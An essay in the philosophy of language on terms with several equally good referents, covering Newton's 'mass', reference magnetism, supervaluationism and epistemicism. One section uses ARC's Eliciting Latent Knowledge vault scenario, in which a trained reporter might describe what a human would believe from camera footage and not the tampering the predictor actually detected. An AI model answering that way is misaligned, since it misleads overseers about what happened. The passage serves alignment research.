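# Unsettled Meaning or Hidden Fact: What a Human Term Refers To When Several Referents Fit Equally Well

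## What does it mean for a human term to have several good referents?

In the philosophy of language, reference is the relation between an expression and what it stands for. The name "London" refers to a city. A general term such as "cat" applies to many things, and philosophers call the set of those things the term's extension. A few expressions get their reference from an explicit decision, as when parents name a child. Most words got theirs without such a decision, because people's use of a word somehow attached it to one part of the world rather than another.

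The way people use a term does not always single out one referent. Physicists before the twentieth century made many claims about "mass", and nothing in modern physics satisfies all of them. Two quantities come close: proper mass (or rest mass), which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which grows with an object's speed. Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, thinks the reference of Newton's word was indeterminate between the two, and that it would be wrong to conclude that it referred to nothing. He calls the objects between which a term is indeterminate "candidate-referents". Philosophers who think one of the rivals is the true referent can also use the label, so a candidate referent, in the broad sense, is any thing, property or quantity that a term could refer to, given how people use it.

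### Ambiguity, vagueness and well-separated candidates

Having several candidate referents is different from being ambiguous. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, and a speaker can choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean "offspring" or "immature offspring". An eighty-year-old woman who says her children have retired can explain that she meant "offspring", which is already one of the word's meanings.

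Even when a speaker has chosen to use "child" to mean "immature offspring", the term has borderline cases, people to whom it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Philosophers call such terms vague. A speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The term has very many candidate meanings that differ only slightly: a human being at most 5,000 days old, at most 5,001 days old, and so on. These small differences give rise to the ancient sorites puzzle, named after the Greek word for "heap". Applied to "child", the argument is: a one-day-old human being is a child; if someone is a child at *n* days, that person is still a child at *n* + 1 days; therefore someone 36,500 days old is a child. The same reasoning, applied grain by grain, leads to the conclusion that a single grain of sand is a heap.

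Some borderline cases can be settled by further inquiry. A mother who cannot tell by eye whether her son is obese can weigh and measure him, and the calculation may settle the matter. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method of inquiry would settle. More measurement does not help, because the measurements are already known and the doubt is about what the word covers.

The indeterminacy of "mass" differs from both the ambiguity and the vagueness of "child". Newton could not have said which of the two quantities he meant, because he had no way of telling them apart. Nor does a long series of tiny steps connect the two quantities. Eklund adds that with a vague term such as "bald", it is also unclear where the borderline cases begin, and he finds nothing like this in the case of "mass". He therefore treats indeterminacy of reference as something wider than vagueness. Philosophers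 developed most of the theories in this area for vague terms such as "heap" and "bald", so a theory that works for those terms may need further argument before it carries over to a term with two distinct candidates.

"The same person" is another such term. It might mean "a person with the same body" or "a person with the same memories", and in ordinary life the two rules always agree. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake with each other's memories. In that case, the rules give opposite answers about which man is the prince, and either answer fits everything people had said before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. O. Quine would have had Locke and his opponents shrug at the question.

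### How usage and naturalness could fix a referent

Whether two candidates do equally well depends on what makes a term refer to anything. On one simple proposal, a term refers to whatever best fits what people say with it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, illustrates this with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. The name can refer to the person who comes closest, even if the fit is imperfect. Lewis holds that if two people fit equally well and nobody fits better, the name refers equally to both. He cites Newton's "mass" as a real example.

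The proposal works for adding a few new names to a language whose other words already refer, but it fails as an account of the whole language at once. Lewis was answering an argument by Hilary Putnam, which relies on the fact that if only fit constrains the interpretation of words, almost any world can satisfy almost any consistent theory in countless ways. According to Williams (2005) in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, nothing would then make "London" a name for London rather than Sydney.

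A permutation argument of the kind that Williams (2011) describes in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* shows how a term could have several equally good referents. Imagine a mapping that swaps London and Sydney and pairs everything else with itself. A new interpretation makes "London" refer to Sydney and applies each predicate to a thing exactly when that thing's partner satisfied the old predicate. "London is in England" is now about Sydney, but it is true exactly when Sydney's partner, London, is in England. Every other sentence also keeps its truth conditions. Since people assert, question and command with whole sentences, their usage fits the perverse interpretation as well as the sensible one.

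Something besides fit must therefore help determine what a term refers to. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argues that reference consists partly in what speakers do and partly in how eligible the referent is. He credits the suggestion to G. H. Merrill, who offered it as advice to Putnam's opponents without accepting it himself. Eligibility depends on naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity instead of an arbitrary grouping. Lewis needs some such distinction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he recognises a property for every set of things, and most sets group things that have little in common. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast negative charge with a far less natural property, which a thing has if it is negatively charged or belongs to a spoon.

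For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those that fundamental physics aims to discover, such as mass and charge. The classes of cats, pencils and puddles are less natural because defining them in terms of those properties takes many steps, though far fewer than defining an utterly miscellaneous class would.

Lewis takes one of his cases from Saul Kripke. Quaddition is an operation that gives the same results as addition unless one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound, in which case it gives 5. Suppose that nobody has yet done a sum with a number above the bound. Then everything a pupil has written fits quadding as well as adding, and the pupil's brain may contain nothing that distinguishes the two. Lewis replies that the pupil still means addition, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction" and addition can be the meaning by default. To mean quaddition, a person would have to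 do something extra, such as announce that intention. Lewis holds that being natural is part of what it takes to be the content of a thought or the referent of a word, not that people have a psychological preference for natural properties.

According to reference magnetism, a term refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit its usage about equally well. This view casts doubt on the stock example of indeterminacy in physics, Newton's use of "mass". Williams reports that physicists now reserve plain "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting because it does not depend on the observer's frame of reference. If so, he suggests, people today will take Newton to have been talking about rest mass. Reference magnetism thus reduces the number of ties between candidates, but Lewis never thought it would remove them all. He wrote that naturalness and fit trade off against each other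 and that "the terms of trade are vague", so some moderate indeterminacy will remain.

A simple rule makes the trade-off easier to think about:

*score = fit − w × length*

Fit measures how well a candidate matches the way people use the term. Length is the length of the candidate's shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. One could measure it by counting the logical connectives in that definition, following a toy suggestion by Williams. The weight *w* sets how much naturalness counts. The rule is only an illustration, not Lewis's own formula. Lewis compares interpretations of a whole language rather than candidates for one word, and he gives no numerical rule for how to trade fit against naturalness.

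Suppose that adding and quadding each have a fit of 90, that their definitions contain 10 and 14 connectives, and that the weight *w* is 0.5. Adding scores 85 and quadding scores 83, so "plus" refers to addition. Candidates tie when they share the highest score, and nearly tie when one leads by a small margin. Two candidates with the same fit and the same length tie at any weight. Other ties depend on the weight. A candidate with a fit of 90 and a length of 10 ties with one that has a fit of 88 and a length of 6 when *w* is exactly 0.5, but the first is ahead at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. If the trade-off between fit and length is vague, there may be no fact about which of those weights is right.

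The rule also has the weaknesses of the theory behind it. Williams notes that it is not obvious how to measure the length of a definition, or even whether every two properties are comparable in naturalness. His earlier paper, *Eligibility and inscrutability* (2007), describes conditions under which Lewis's appeal to eligibility gives the wrong referents. Still, almost any theory on which several standards jointly fix reference allows for ties, so the questions about ties arise even if Lewis is wrong about the standards.

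### The vault and the rebuilt diamond

A problem from AI safety research gives these questions a practical setting. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. Its owners cannot work out how to operate it, so they train an AI model, the predictor. Given what the vault's camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The owners then pick a sequence whose forecast looks good.

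The predicted footage can look fine even though the diamond is gone, because some sequence of actions might replace the stone with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the footage doesn't show it. The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions in ordinary language by drawing on those calculations. But they can check its answers only where they already understand what happened. In all those cases, a reporter that describes what the predictor's calculations represent will give the same answers as one that describes what a human would believe after watching the footage. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the first kind of reporter.

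An honest reporter has to translate the predictor's picture of the world into the human one. The owners think about whether the diamond is "inside the vault", while the predictor may record what is at each point in space. Translation is easy here, since the reporter can check which points lie in the vault. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues suppose that there is some "real" correspondence between the human picture and the world, and another between the predictor's picture and the world, and that the reporter should translate by combining these correspondences. They acknowledge that they cannot specify the correspondences precisely, or even explain why they should exist. If a human term has two candidate referents, there are two ways to translate it.

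Suppose the vault contains a machine that takes the diamond apart atom by atom, stores the atoms, and later puts each one back in its original place. The predictor has tracked every atom throughout. The owner asks the reporter, "Is it the same diamond?" If "same diamond" means one that has existed without interruption, the answer is "no", because for a while the vault held only loose carbon. If it means the same atoms in the same arrangement, the answer is "yes".

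Christiano and colleagues mention nearly the reverse of this case, in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. They call it a "non-central" example of robbery and set it aside because they limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers. The two candidates sort the cases as follows.

| What happens | Unbroken existence | Same atoms, same arrangement |
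|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | same diamond | same diamond |
| A thief swaps it for a fake | different | different |
| Someone replaces its atoms one by one | same diamond | different |
| A machine takes it apart and rebuilds it | different | same diamond |

Jewellers, thieves and insurers have only ever had to deal with cases like those in the first two rows, so their usage fits both candidates equally well. (The second candidate has to allow for the few atoms that a stone loses in ordinary handling.)

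Equal naturalness is more open to dispute. Eklund discusses Carl Ginet's "monewment", an invented kind of object that counts as the same monument even after someone destroys all its matter at once and later replaces it with new matter. Eklund accepts that such things exist but notes that many philosophers would find them less natural than ordinary objects. Someone with that reaction might say the same of a diamond that survives being a store of loose atoms, and the second candidate would then score lower on the scoring rule. The rebuilt diamond has a better claim to naturalness than the monewment, since it gets back its own matter in its own structure. Nobody has written out either candidate's definition in the vocabulary of physics to compare their lengths. In the example, the two candidates are assumed to be equally natural, which makes the case a tie.

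On the semantic-indecision view, nobody has settled which of the two candidates "same diamond" refers to, so neither "yes" nor "no" is determinately right. According to epistemicism, the term does refer to one of them, so one answer is right, but nobody can know which.

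## What does it mean to say that nobody settled which referent is meant?

The philosopher Hartry Field made Newton's "mass" a standard example of indeterminate reference. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), he discussed two principles of Newtonian physics, that an object's momentum equals its mass times its velocity and that its mass is the same for every observer. As Eklund explains in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2013), these cannot both be right if relativity is correct, because an object's momentum divided by its velocity has different values for observers who move relative to each other.

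Suppose a probe with a proper mass of 1 kilogram flies past an observer at 0.6 times the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is its proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. The square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. In units where the speed of light is 1, the probe's momentum is its relativistic mass times its velocity, or 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Its proper mass times its velocity is only 0.6. So "momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass but not of proper mass.

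A second observer, travelling alongside the probe, sees it at rest and measures its relativistic mass as 1 kilogram. The two observers disagree about the relativistic mass but agree that the proper mass is 1 kilogram. So "mass is the same for every observer" is true of proper mass but not of relativistic mass. Newton could not have noticed the difference, because the Earth orbits the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion.

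Einstein refuted the principle about momentum if Newton's word "mass" referred to proper mass, and the principle about observers if it referred to relativistic mass. According to Eklund, Field thinks Einstein refuted neither. Each principle is true of one of the quantities, and both quantities come close to satisfying everything Newtonians said about mass, so Field sees no basis for calling either one the referent.

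He also rejects the idea that such a word refers to nothing. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, explains why with an older term, "heavier than". Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, which is the pull of gravity on it. The two correlate almost perfectly at the Earth's surface. Some of what people said may have fitted mass better, but Field guesses that equally important remarks fitted weight better. If the term had referred to nothing, nobody would ever have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which he finds hard to accept.

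A 12-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram stone on the Earth, but it weighs less. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth as strong as the Earth's, so the stone there weighs only as much as a 2-kilogram stone would on the Earth. Field's view implies that there is no determinate fact about whether the stone on the Moon is heavier in the pre-Newtonian sense. If both stones are on the Earth, the 12-kilogram one has more mass and more weight, so the old claim that it is heavier is determinately true.

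Field's term for this relation is partial denotation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he holds that Newtonian "mass" partially refers to proper mass and partially to relativistic mass. Usage tied the word to both quantities without determining which one it meant. The word did not stand for a mixture or an average of the two. A sentence containing it is determinately true when it is true whichever of the two quantities we assign to the word.

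Some philosophers doubt that the two quantities ever fit "mass" equally well. In *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, Rivadulla disputes the view of the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend that "mass" changed its reference when relativity replaced Newton's theory. Rivadulla argues that special relativity supports treating an object's mass as a characteristic property of the object. That description suits proper mass much better than a quantity that varies with the observer. Field could answer that this favours the principle about observers over the principle about momentum, and that Newtonians relied on both. That answer is weaker against a reference magnetist who thinks that proper mass is the more natural quantity. Even if "mass" never had two equally good candidate referents, the example still illustrates what such a case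 would be like.

Field thinks the problem also affects current theories. The philosopher Steve Leeds grants that earlier scientists used indeterminate terms but denies that it makes sense to call our own terms indeterminate. Field replies that physicists can already point to likely cases. Einstein's theory of gravity uses a quantity called the Ricci tensor, and physicists generally believe that such quantities make no physical sense at sufficiently small scales. They go on using the term until they have a replacement. Field thinks it unlikely that the term straightforwardly refers to something, or that it straightforwardly refers to nothing.

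### Making a term precise

Lewis described vagueness as semantic indecision. In a passage that Merricks quotes in *Locating Vagueness*, Lewis considers why it is vague where the Australian outback begins. His answer is that the word could stand for any of many regions, each with its own border, and that no one has been "fool enough" to insist on one of them.

The word "indecision" is slightly misleading for a case like Newton's, since he did not know there was anything to decide. Eklund uses the label only for terms with incomplete definitions and treats "mass" as a different kind of indeterminacy. In a wider sense, the label covers any term whose users never settled which candidate it refers to, even if they could not have told the candidates apart.

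The philosopher Kit Fine worked out a formal theory of such terms in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He invents a predicate of whole numbers, "nice", and defines it only in part. A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15. A precisification completes the definition without overturning anything it already settles. Three numbers are undecided, so there are 2³ = 8 precisifications. On all eight, 16 is nice and 12 is not, but 14 is nice on only four.

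A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Philosophers call theories built on this idea supervaluationist. Newton's "mass" has only two precisifications, so a small table can show how such a theory works. The table describes the probe from the standpoint of the observer it passes at 0.6 times the speed of light.

| Sentence | "Mass" means proper mass | "Mass" means relativistic mass | Result |
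|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's mass is 1 kilogram | true | false | neither |
| The probe's mass is not 1 kilogram | false | true | neither |
| The probe's mass is 1 kilogram or it is not | true | true | supertrue |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| Mass is the same for every observer | true | false | neither |
| Both of these principles hold | false | false | superfalse |

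The third row has the form "A or not A". On each precisification exactly one half is true, so the whole sentence is true. But the true half differs between precisifications, so neither half is supertrue. The last three rows match what Field says about Newton, which is that the conjunction of the two principles is false on either understanding of "mass", although neither principle is false on both.

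To say that something is unsettled, supervaluationists add the word "determinately" to the language. "Determinately A" is true exactly when A is true on every precisification. Since "the probe's mass is 1 kilogram" is true on only one of them, "determinately, the probe's mass is 1 kilogram" is false, and so is "determinately, the probe's mass is not 1 kilogram". So "A or not A" is supertrue while "determinately A or determinately not A" is superfalse. (For many vague terms it is also unclear which precisifications are admissible, a complication known as higher-order vagueness.)

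Fine argues that we cannot handle unsettled sentences with a simpler theory that gives them a third truth value, "indefinite", and calculates the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because nothing can be both. But "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it only repeats an indefinite sentence. Both compounds join two indefinite sentences with "and", yet they have different values, so no rule based only on the values of the parts can get both right.

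Fine calls the logical links between unsettled sentences penumbral connections. Some link different cases of one term, so that if Herbert counts as bald, a man with fewer hairs does too. Others link different terms, so that if a blob on the border between pink and red counts as pink, it does not also count as red. A precisification has to respect both kinds. No precisification therefore makes the blob both colours, and "the blob is pink and red" is superfalse. If pink and red are the only colours in the range, "the blob is pink or red" is supertrue.

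The same rule matters for terms with two distinct candidates. Suppose we made the pre-Newtonian vocabulary precise by letting "heavier" mean "greater in mass" and "lighter" mean "smaller in weight". A 12-kilogram stone on the Moon would then be both heavier and lighter than a 5-kilogram stone on the Earth. No one who used those words would have accepted that, so both terms must concern mass or both must concern weight. A precisification therefore has to make the whole language precise at once, not each word separately.

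Supervaluationists use this apparatus to answer the sorites puzzle about "child". Every precisification sets some day as the last day of childhood, so the premise that a child at *n* days is always still a child at *n* + 1 days is superfalse. But the precisifications differ on which day that is, so no particular day is determinately the last. In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine (2017) proposes a different approach from the one he defended in 1975. Many other philosophers still use the earlier theory, but they disagree about how supertruth is related to truth.

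### Truth as supertruth

In his 1975 paper, Fine identifies truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity. His reason is that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". If a sentence would be true however its missing meaning were filled in, the missing meaning doesn't prevent it from being true.

On this version, "the probe's mass is 1 kilogram" is neither true nor false. That contradicts bivalence, the principle that every meaningful statement is one or the other. The view still keeps the law of excluded middle, which says that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true. The two principles are so closely linked in ordinary logic that people often confuse them, and much of the resistance to this version arises because it rejects one and keeps the other.

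The best-known objection to supervaluationism is that it allows a sentence with "or" to be true when neither half is true. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, describe a patch of colour between pink and red. They do not find "the patch is pink or the patch is red" true at all. They would want to ask which colour it is, but there is no answer, and no good explanation of why we wouldn't know the answer if there were one. The same problem arises with "there is a last day of childhood", which is supertrue even though no sentence naming a particular day as the last is supertrue.

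Fine counts sentences like the one about the patch as evidence for his theory, because the penumbral connection between "pink" and "red" rules out any other possibility. One of Braun and Sider's own examples shows that intuitions can favour him. In it, James Bond must draw a card whose colour determines how he will die. If it is red, he must fight a bull, and if it is pink, he will be poisoned, but he is a skilled bullfighter and carries an antidote. The card he draws is on the border between the two colours. Bond can say with relief that it is pink or red and that he will survive either way. Braun and Sider agree that the sentence sounds much better here, though the impression fades if someone asks how his captor will classify the card.

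Another reply, from Roberts in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, uses an invented game in which players can make a US president their favourite just by saying so. A player may also decide little by little. Suppose she says only that her favourite is a twentieth-century president. All the presidents of that century were Democrats or Republicans, so the other players must accept that her favourite was a Democrat or a Republican. But the rules do not yet make it correct to say that he was a Democrat, or to say that he was a Republican.

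The game shows that a community can have sensible rules for using a sentence with "or" before anything settles which half to use. It doesn't settle whether such a sentence is *true*. Someone who shares Braun and Sider's intuition could accept everything about the game and conclude only that people may sometimes assert a disjunction that isn't true.

Identifying truth with supertruth also conflicts with the T-schema, the principle that "P" is true if and only if P. Let P be "the probe's mass is 1 kilogram". P is not supertrue, so "'P' is true" is false on both precisifications. But P is true on the precisification where "mass" means proper mass. On that precisification, the left side of the T-schema is false and the right side is true, so the T-schema is not supertrue, although it looks like part of the definition of "true".

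*Supervaluationism about Vague Names Cannot Account for Statements about Those Names* (Heagren 2024) discusses a reply by the philosopher Rosanna Keefe. She reads "if and only if" as a claim that each side entails the other, so that "'P' is true" is supertrue whenever P is, and vice versa. Keefe adds that people's reasons for believing the principle come from cases in which they are in a position to assert P, and so are not evidence about cases in which P is unsettled. Her reading preserves the ordinary step from "snow is white" to "it is true that snow is white", but not the principle as people usually understand it, which requires the two sides to have the same status in unsettled cases too.

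This version also requires a restriction on ordinary logic. P entails "determinately P", because whenever P is supertrue, "determinately P" is too. So "determinately P or determinately not P" follows from P, and for the same reason from "not P". Ordinary reasoning by cases would then let us infer it from "P or not P". But "P or not P" is true of the probe and the conclusion is false, so a supervaluationist who equates truth with supertruth has to restrict reasoning by cases. Roberts notes that Keefe thinks the restriction is less serious than it looks. It does not affect arguments that do not contain "determinately", and most arguments outside philosophy do not contain it.

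### Supervaluationism without gaps

None of these problems comes from precisifications themselves. Roberts points out that the answer to the sorites puzzle needs only the assumption that supertrue sentences are true and superfalse ones are false, with no view about the sentences in between. He proposes keeping that assumption and treating "true" like any other word whose application can vary between precisifications.

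On this view, "'P' is true" is true on a precisification exactly when P is true on it. If "mass" means proper mass, then "the probe's mass is 1 kilogram" is true, and so is the sentence that calls it true. If "mass" means relativistic mass, both are false. The two sentences have the same truth value on every precisification, so every instance of "'P' is true if and only if P" is supertrue. Every instance of bivalence is also supertrue, as is the principle that a true sentence with "or" has a true half, and ordinary logic needs no restrictions.

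Roberts also thinks this version is more faithful to the original idea. The sentence "'The probe's mass is 1 kilogram' is either true or false" comes out true on each way of making the whole language precise, including the word "true", so someone who accepts whatever is true on every precisification should accept it. The version with gaps makes an exception for talk about truth, and Roberts sees no good reason for one. According to Braun and Sider, Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin (1995) also refuse to identify truth with supertruth, but use supertruth to capture part of the ordinary notion of truth.

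The gapless version can sound much like epistemicism, because its defenders say that the sentence about the probe is true or false but decline to say which. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, anticipated the view in his book *Vagueness* (1994) and concluded that "of supervaluationism, nothing remains articulate". He argued that once supervaluationists separate "determinately" from "true", they need another way to explain what "determinately" means. He thought they could explain it only by saying that a case is indeterminate when competent speakers cannot know the answer, which is what epistemicists believe.

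Heagren reports a further step in Williamson's argument. If every sentence is true or false, at most one precisification can give all of them their actual truth values. Every other precisification must assign at least one wrong truth value, so it is hard to see why it should count as admissible.

Roberts distinguishes two things people may mean when they say there is "a fact of the matter". One is only that a sentence is true or false, and the other is that the world, together with the facts that give words their meanings, determines which it is. Those meaning-giving facts may include patterns of use, causal links and naturalness. Roberts holds that they determine that the sentence about the probe has a truth value, because they fix how we use "true" and "false", but that they do not determine which truth value it has. An epistemicist thinks that they do determine which one, in a way that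 we cannot discover.

This gives "determinately" a meaning without mentioning truth or knowledge. It also suggests an answer to the argument about admissible precisifications. "Exactly one precisification is correct" is true on every precisification, because on each one, that precisification is the correct one. So Roberts can accept the sentence while denying that anything picks out a particular precisification as correct. The other precisifications are admissible because no fact about usage or the world counts against them.

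I think this is enough to show that the two views are different.

The two sides disagree about whether usage and the world select one referent, and they would still disagree if they accepted all the same logic. But the gapless version has its own awkward consequence, which is that a sentence can be true although nothing has determined that it is true rather than false. Roberts regards this as an improvement on epistemicism because it requires no brute fact about where the boundary of "heap" or "bald" lies. A critic may still find it strange to call a sentence true when nothing makes it true rather than false.

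### Strictly untrue, but close enough

Braun and Sider take that reaction much further. They agree that a vague word has many equally good candidate meanings, but they think a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false. If someone says "bats have wings" and nothing settles whether the speaker means the animals or the sports equipment, the sentence isn't yet true or false. They say the same of sentences that contain vague words. Since almost every English sentence contains one, they conclude that almost nothing anyone says is true, including "a man with no hairs on his head is bald" and "snow is white".

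They do not want people to stop talking in this way. They call a sentence approximately true if it is true on every legitimate way of giving it one meaning, a condition other philosophers call supertruth. The differences between those meanings usually do not matter to anyone, so speakers can ignore them and treat the sentence as if it had a single meaning. Strictly, speakers then fall short of saying only what is true, but they come as close as anyone ever does.

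Braun and Sider call a sentence "approximately true" when it is exactly true on every candidate meaning. If a jar contains 256,292 pennies, "the number of pennies in the jar is 256,291" is nearly right but not approximately true in their sense. At the speeds Newton knew, "momentum is mass times velocity" is almost exactly right when "mass" means proper mass, but it is still slightly false on that reading, so it isn't approximately true either. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is approximately true, since it is exactly true of both proper mass and relativistic mass.

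This account explains why "the patch is pink or red" sounds wrong even though it is approximately true. The sentence draws attention to the vagueness of the colour words, so speakers can no longer ignore it. Bond can still ignore it because he cares only about surviving. The account also avoids the trouble with "'P' is true if and only if P". Braun and Sider do not take "true" to mean "approximately true", so they can let its meaning vary together with that of P. Every instance of the principle is then approximately true.

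An obvious objection is that the theory applies to itself. Braun and Sider wrote it in English, with vague terms such as "legitimate", so by their own standard it is untrue. They accept this, but say that their sentences are approximately true and that nobody achieves more than that in ordinary life or in science. The reply is consistent, but it means they can't reject a rival theory merely because it is untrue.

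Braun and Sider face a more technical difficulty with the word "expresses". They want to say that "snow is white" does not express a unique proposition, where a proposition is the claim about the world that a sentence is used to make. But if every precise meaning that "expresses" could have pairs the sentence with exactly one proposition, their claim is false on every such meaning. They answer that these candidate meanings change when people attend to vagueness. In everyday talk, each candidate pairs a sentence with one proposition, but in discussions of vagueness, each pairs it with many.

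### Can the theory describe its own subject?

The difficulty about "expresses" has a counterpart for names, and Heagren thinks it defeats supervaluationism about them altogether. "Everest" is a vague name, because nothing settles exactly which rocks at its foot belong to the mountain. A supervaluationist says that many precisely bounded chunks of matter are candidates for its referent, and that "Everest is entirely in Asia" is true because every candidate is. But Heagren considers two sentences that mention the name, both of which seem plainly true. The identity sentence is "the referent or referents of 'Everest' is/are identical with Everest", and the vagueness sentence is "Everest's name is vague".

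Heagren argues that every supervaluationist theory of names must take one of two forms. In the first, a precisification gives the name a single referent, both when people use the name and when they talk about it. The identity sentence is then true on every precisification, but Heagren concludes that the vagueness sentence is false on all of them, because the name has only one referent on each. In the second, a precisification supplies one chunk of matter when people use the name, but leaves the name with many referents when they talk about it. The vagueness sentence is then true, but the identity sentence fails because it equates a single chunk with many.

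Lewis had considered a similar objection and replied that the supervaluationist rule is only a presumption, which listeners suspend when it would make nonsense of what someone is trying to say. They might then interpret the identity sentence in one way and the vagueness sentence in the other. Heagren objects that this is complicated and lacks independent support. He also combines the two sentences: "Everest's name is vague, and its referent or referents is/are identical with Everest." The name is mentioned only once here, so if a listener interprets that mention in a single way, one half of the sentence will be false. The combined sentence also raises a problem for Braun and Sider's answer about "expresses", which likewise depends on a change of interpretation between contexts.

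A better reply starts from an idea in Field's 2000 paper. He discusses "*i*", the name of one of the two square roots of −1, which have the same mathematical properties. Field thinks nothing settles which root the name refers to. The sentence "'*i*' refers to *i*" is still determinately true, because the interpretation of "refers" varies with the interpretation of the name. Any acceptable interpretation that assigns one of the roots to "*i*" must also interpret "refers" as pairing the name with that root and nothing else. The two interpretations are linked because we learn to use "refers" by accepting sentences of this kind.

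The same link makes the identity sentence about Everest true on every precisification. The vagueness sentence then needs a reading that compares precisifications, as "determinately" does. We can take "'Everest' is vague" to mean that there is no object to which the name determinately refers. That is also true on every precisification, because the referent differs between them, though it is still determinately true that the name refers to something. The combined sentence is therefore also true, even though it mentions the name only once.

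Heagren considers a closely related proposal, which he adapts from Williamson. He admits that it makes both sentences true, but calls this a Pyrrhic victory. If exactly one precisification assigns the right object, the name has a hidden referent and epistemicism is correct. If none does, he thinks supervaluationists no longer have any general notion of vague reference to explain and cannot say how it differs from precise reference.

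On Roberts's distinction, a name's reference is precise if usage and the world determine one object as its referent, and vague if they leave several candidates. Heagren's argument shows that a list of precisifications cannot explain indeterminacy by itself, since an epistemicist could use the same list to record what speakers do not know. But the argument does not refute supervaluationism about names if supervaluationists add Roberts's explanation to the list.

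Field gives a similar warning about his own proposal. The link between "refers" and "*i*" shows how indeterminacy in the name would carry over to "refers", but it does not explain what that indeterminacy is. Someone who thinks that sentences such as "'*i*' refers to *i*" are all there is to know about reference cannot explain it by saying that the name has two candidate referents. Field therefore looks for an account of indeterminacy that does not depend on a theory of reference, starting with how strongly a person should believe an unsettled sentence.

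## What does it mean to say that there is one referent we cannot know?

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. On their view, there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, childhood has a last day, and the Australian outback has an exact border. A borderline case is one in which we don't know whether the word applies because we don't know where its boundary is.

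Williamson's *Vagueness* is the best-known defence of the view, and Roy Sorensen is its other leading defender. According to Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, both men accept sharp lines as a drawback. But epistemicists can reason by cases without restriction, keep the T-schema, and hold that whenever a sentence with "or" is true, one of its halves is true. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, quote Williamson's judgement that classical logic and semantics are "vastly superior" to the alternatives in simplicity, power, past success and fit with theories in other fields.

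Epistemicism also answers the sorites puzzle. The premise that one more day never ends childhood is false, because one particular day does end it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, denying the premise in classical logic already implies a sharp threshold. Epistemicists accept this and say that we cannot know where the threshold is.

Roberts's gapless supervaluationism has the same logical advantages as epistemicism, so logic alone is no reason to prefer epistemicism. Williamson, unlike Roberts, thinks that usage and the world determine which candidate is the referent, so he has to explain how they could do this so exactly and why we cannot find out which one it is.

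### The argument from bivalence

Williamson also argues that his opponents cannot consistently state their view. Pelletier and Stainton, who reject the argument, set it out in steps. Let P be the sentence "this pile is a heap", said of a borderline pile.

1. Suppose that neither P nor its negation is true.
2. P is true if and only if the pile is a heap.
3. The negation of P is true if and only if the pile is not a heap.
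4. So, putting the right-hand sides of 2 and 3 into 1, it is not the case that the pile either is a heap or is not a heap.
5. So the pile is not a heap, and it is also not the case that it is not a heap.

The last line is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system that does not assume that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true.

A more direct version starts from the law of excluded middle, which supervaluationists accept. Either the pile is a heap or it is not. By steps 2 and 3, either P or its negation is true. If "false" means having a true negation, then P is either true or false, as bivalence requires.

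Most opponents reject steps 2 and 3, which are instances of the T-schema. Supervaluationists who identify truth with supertruth have to reject them anyway. A logician who gives borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", rejects only half of each. This logician accepts that if P is true, the pile is a heap, but rejects the converse. When P is indefinite, "P is true" is false, so the inference from P to "P is true" can lead from an indefinite sentence to a false one.

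Pelletier and Stainton also describe a way to resist step 1. Once there are three values, "not" can mean two different things.

| Value of P | "Not P", on the usual three-valued reading | "Not P", meaning that P has some value other than true |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| indefinite | indefinite | true |
| false | true | true |

In the right-hand column, "not P" is true whenever P is indefinite. So for every sentence, either it or its negation is true, and someone who believes in three values has no reason to assert step 1. This reply blocks the argument, but its users lose much of what they presumably wanted. "This is not a heap" becomes true of every borderline pile, so there is a sharp line between the smallest pile of which "heap" is true and the next smaller pile.

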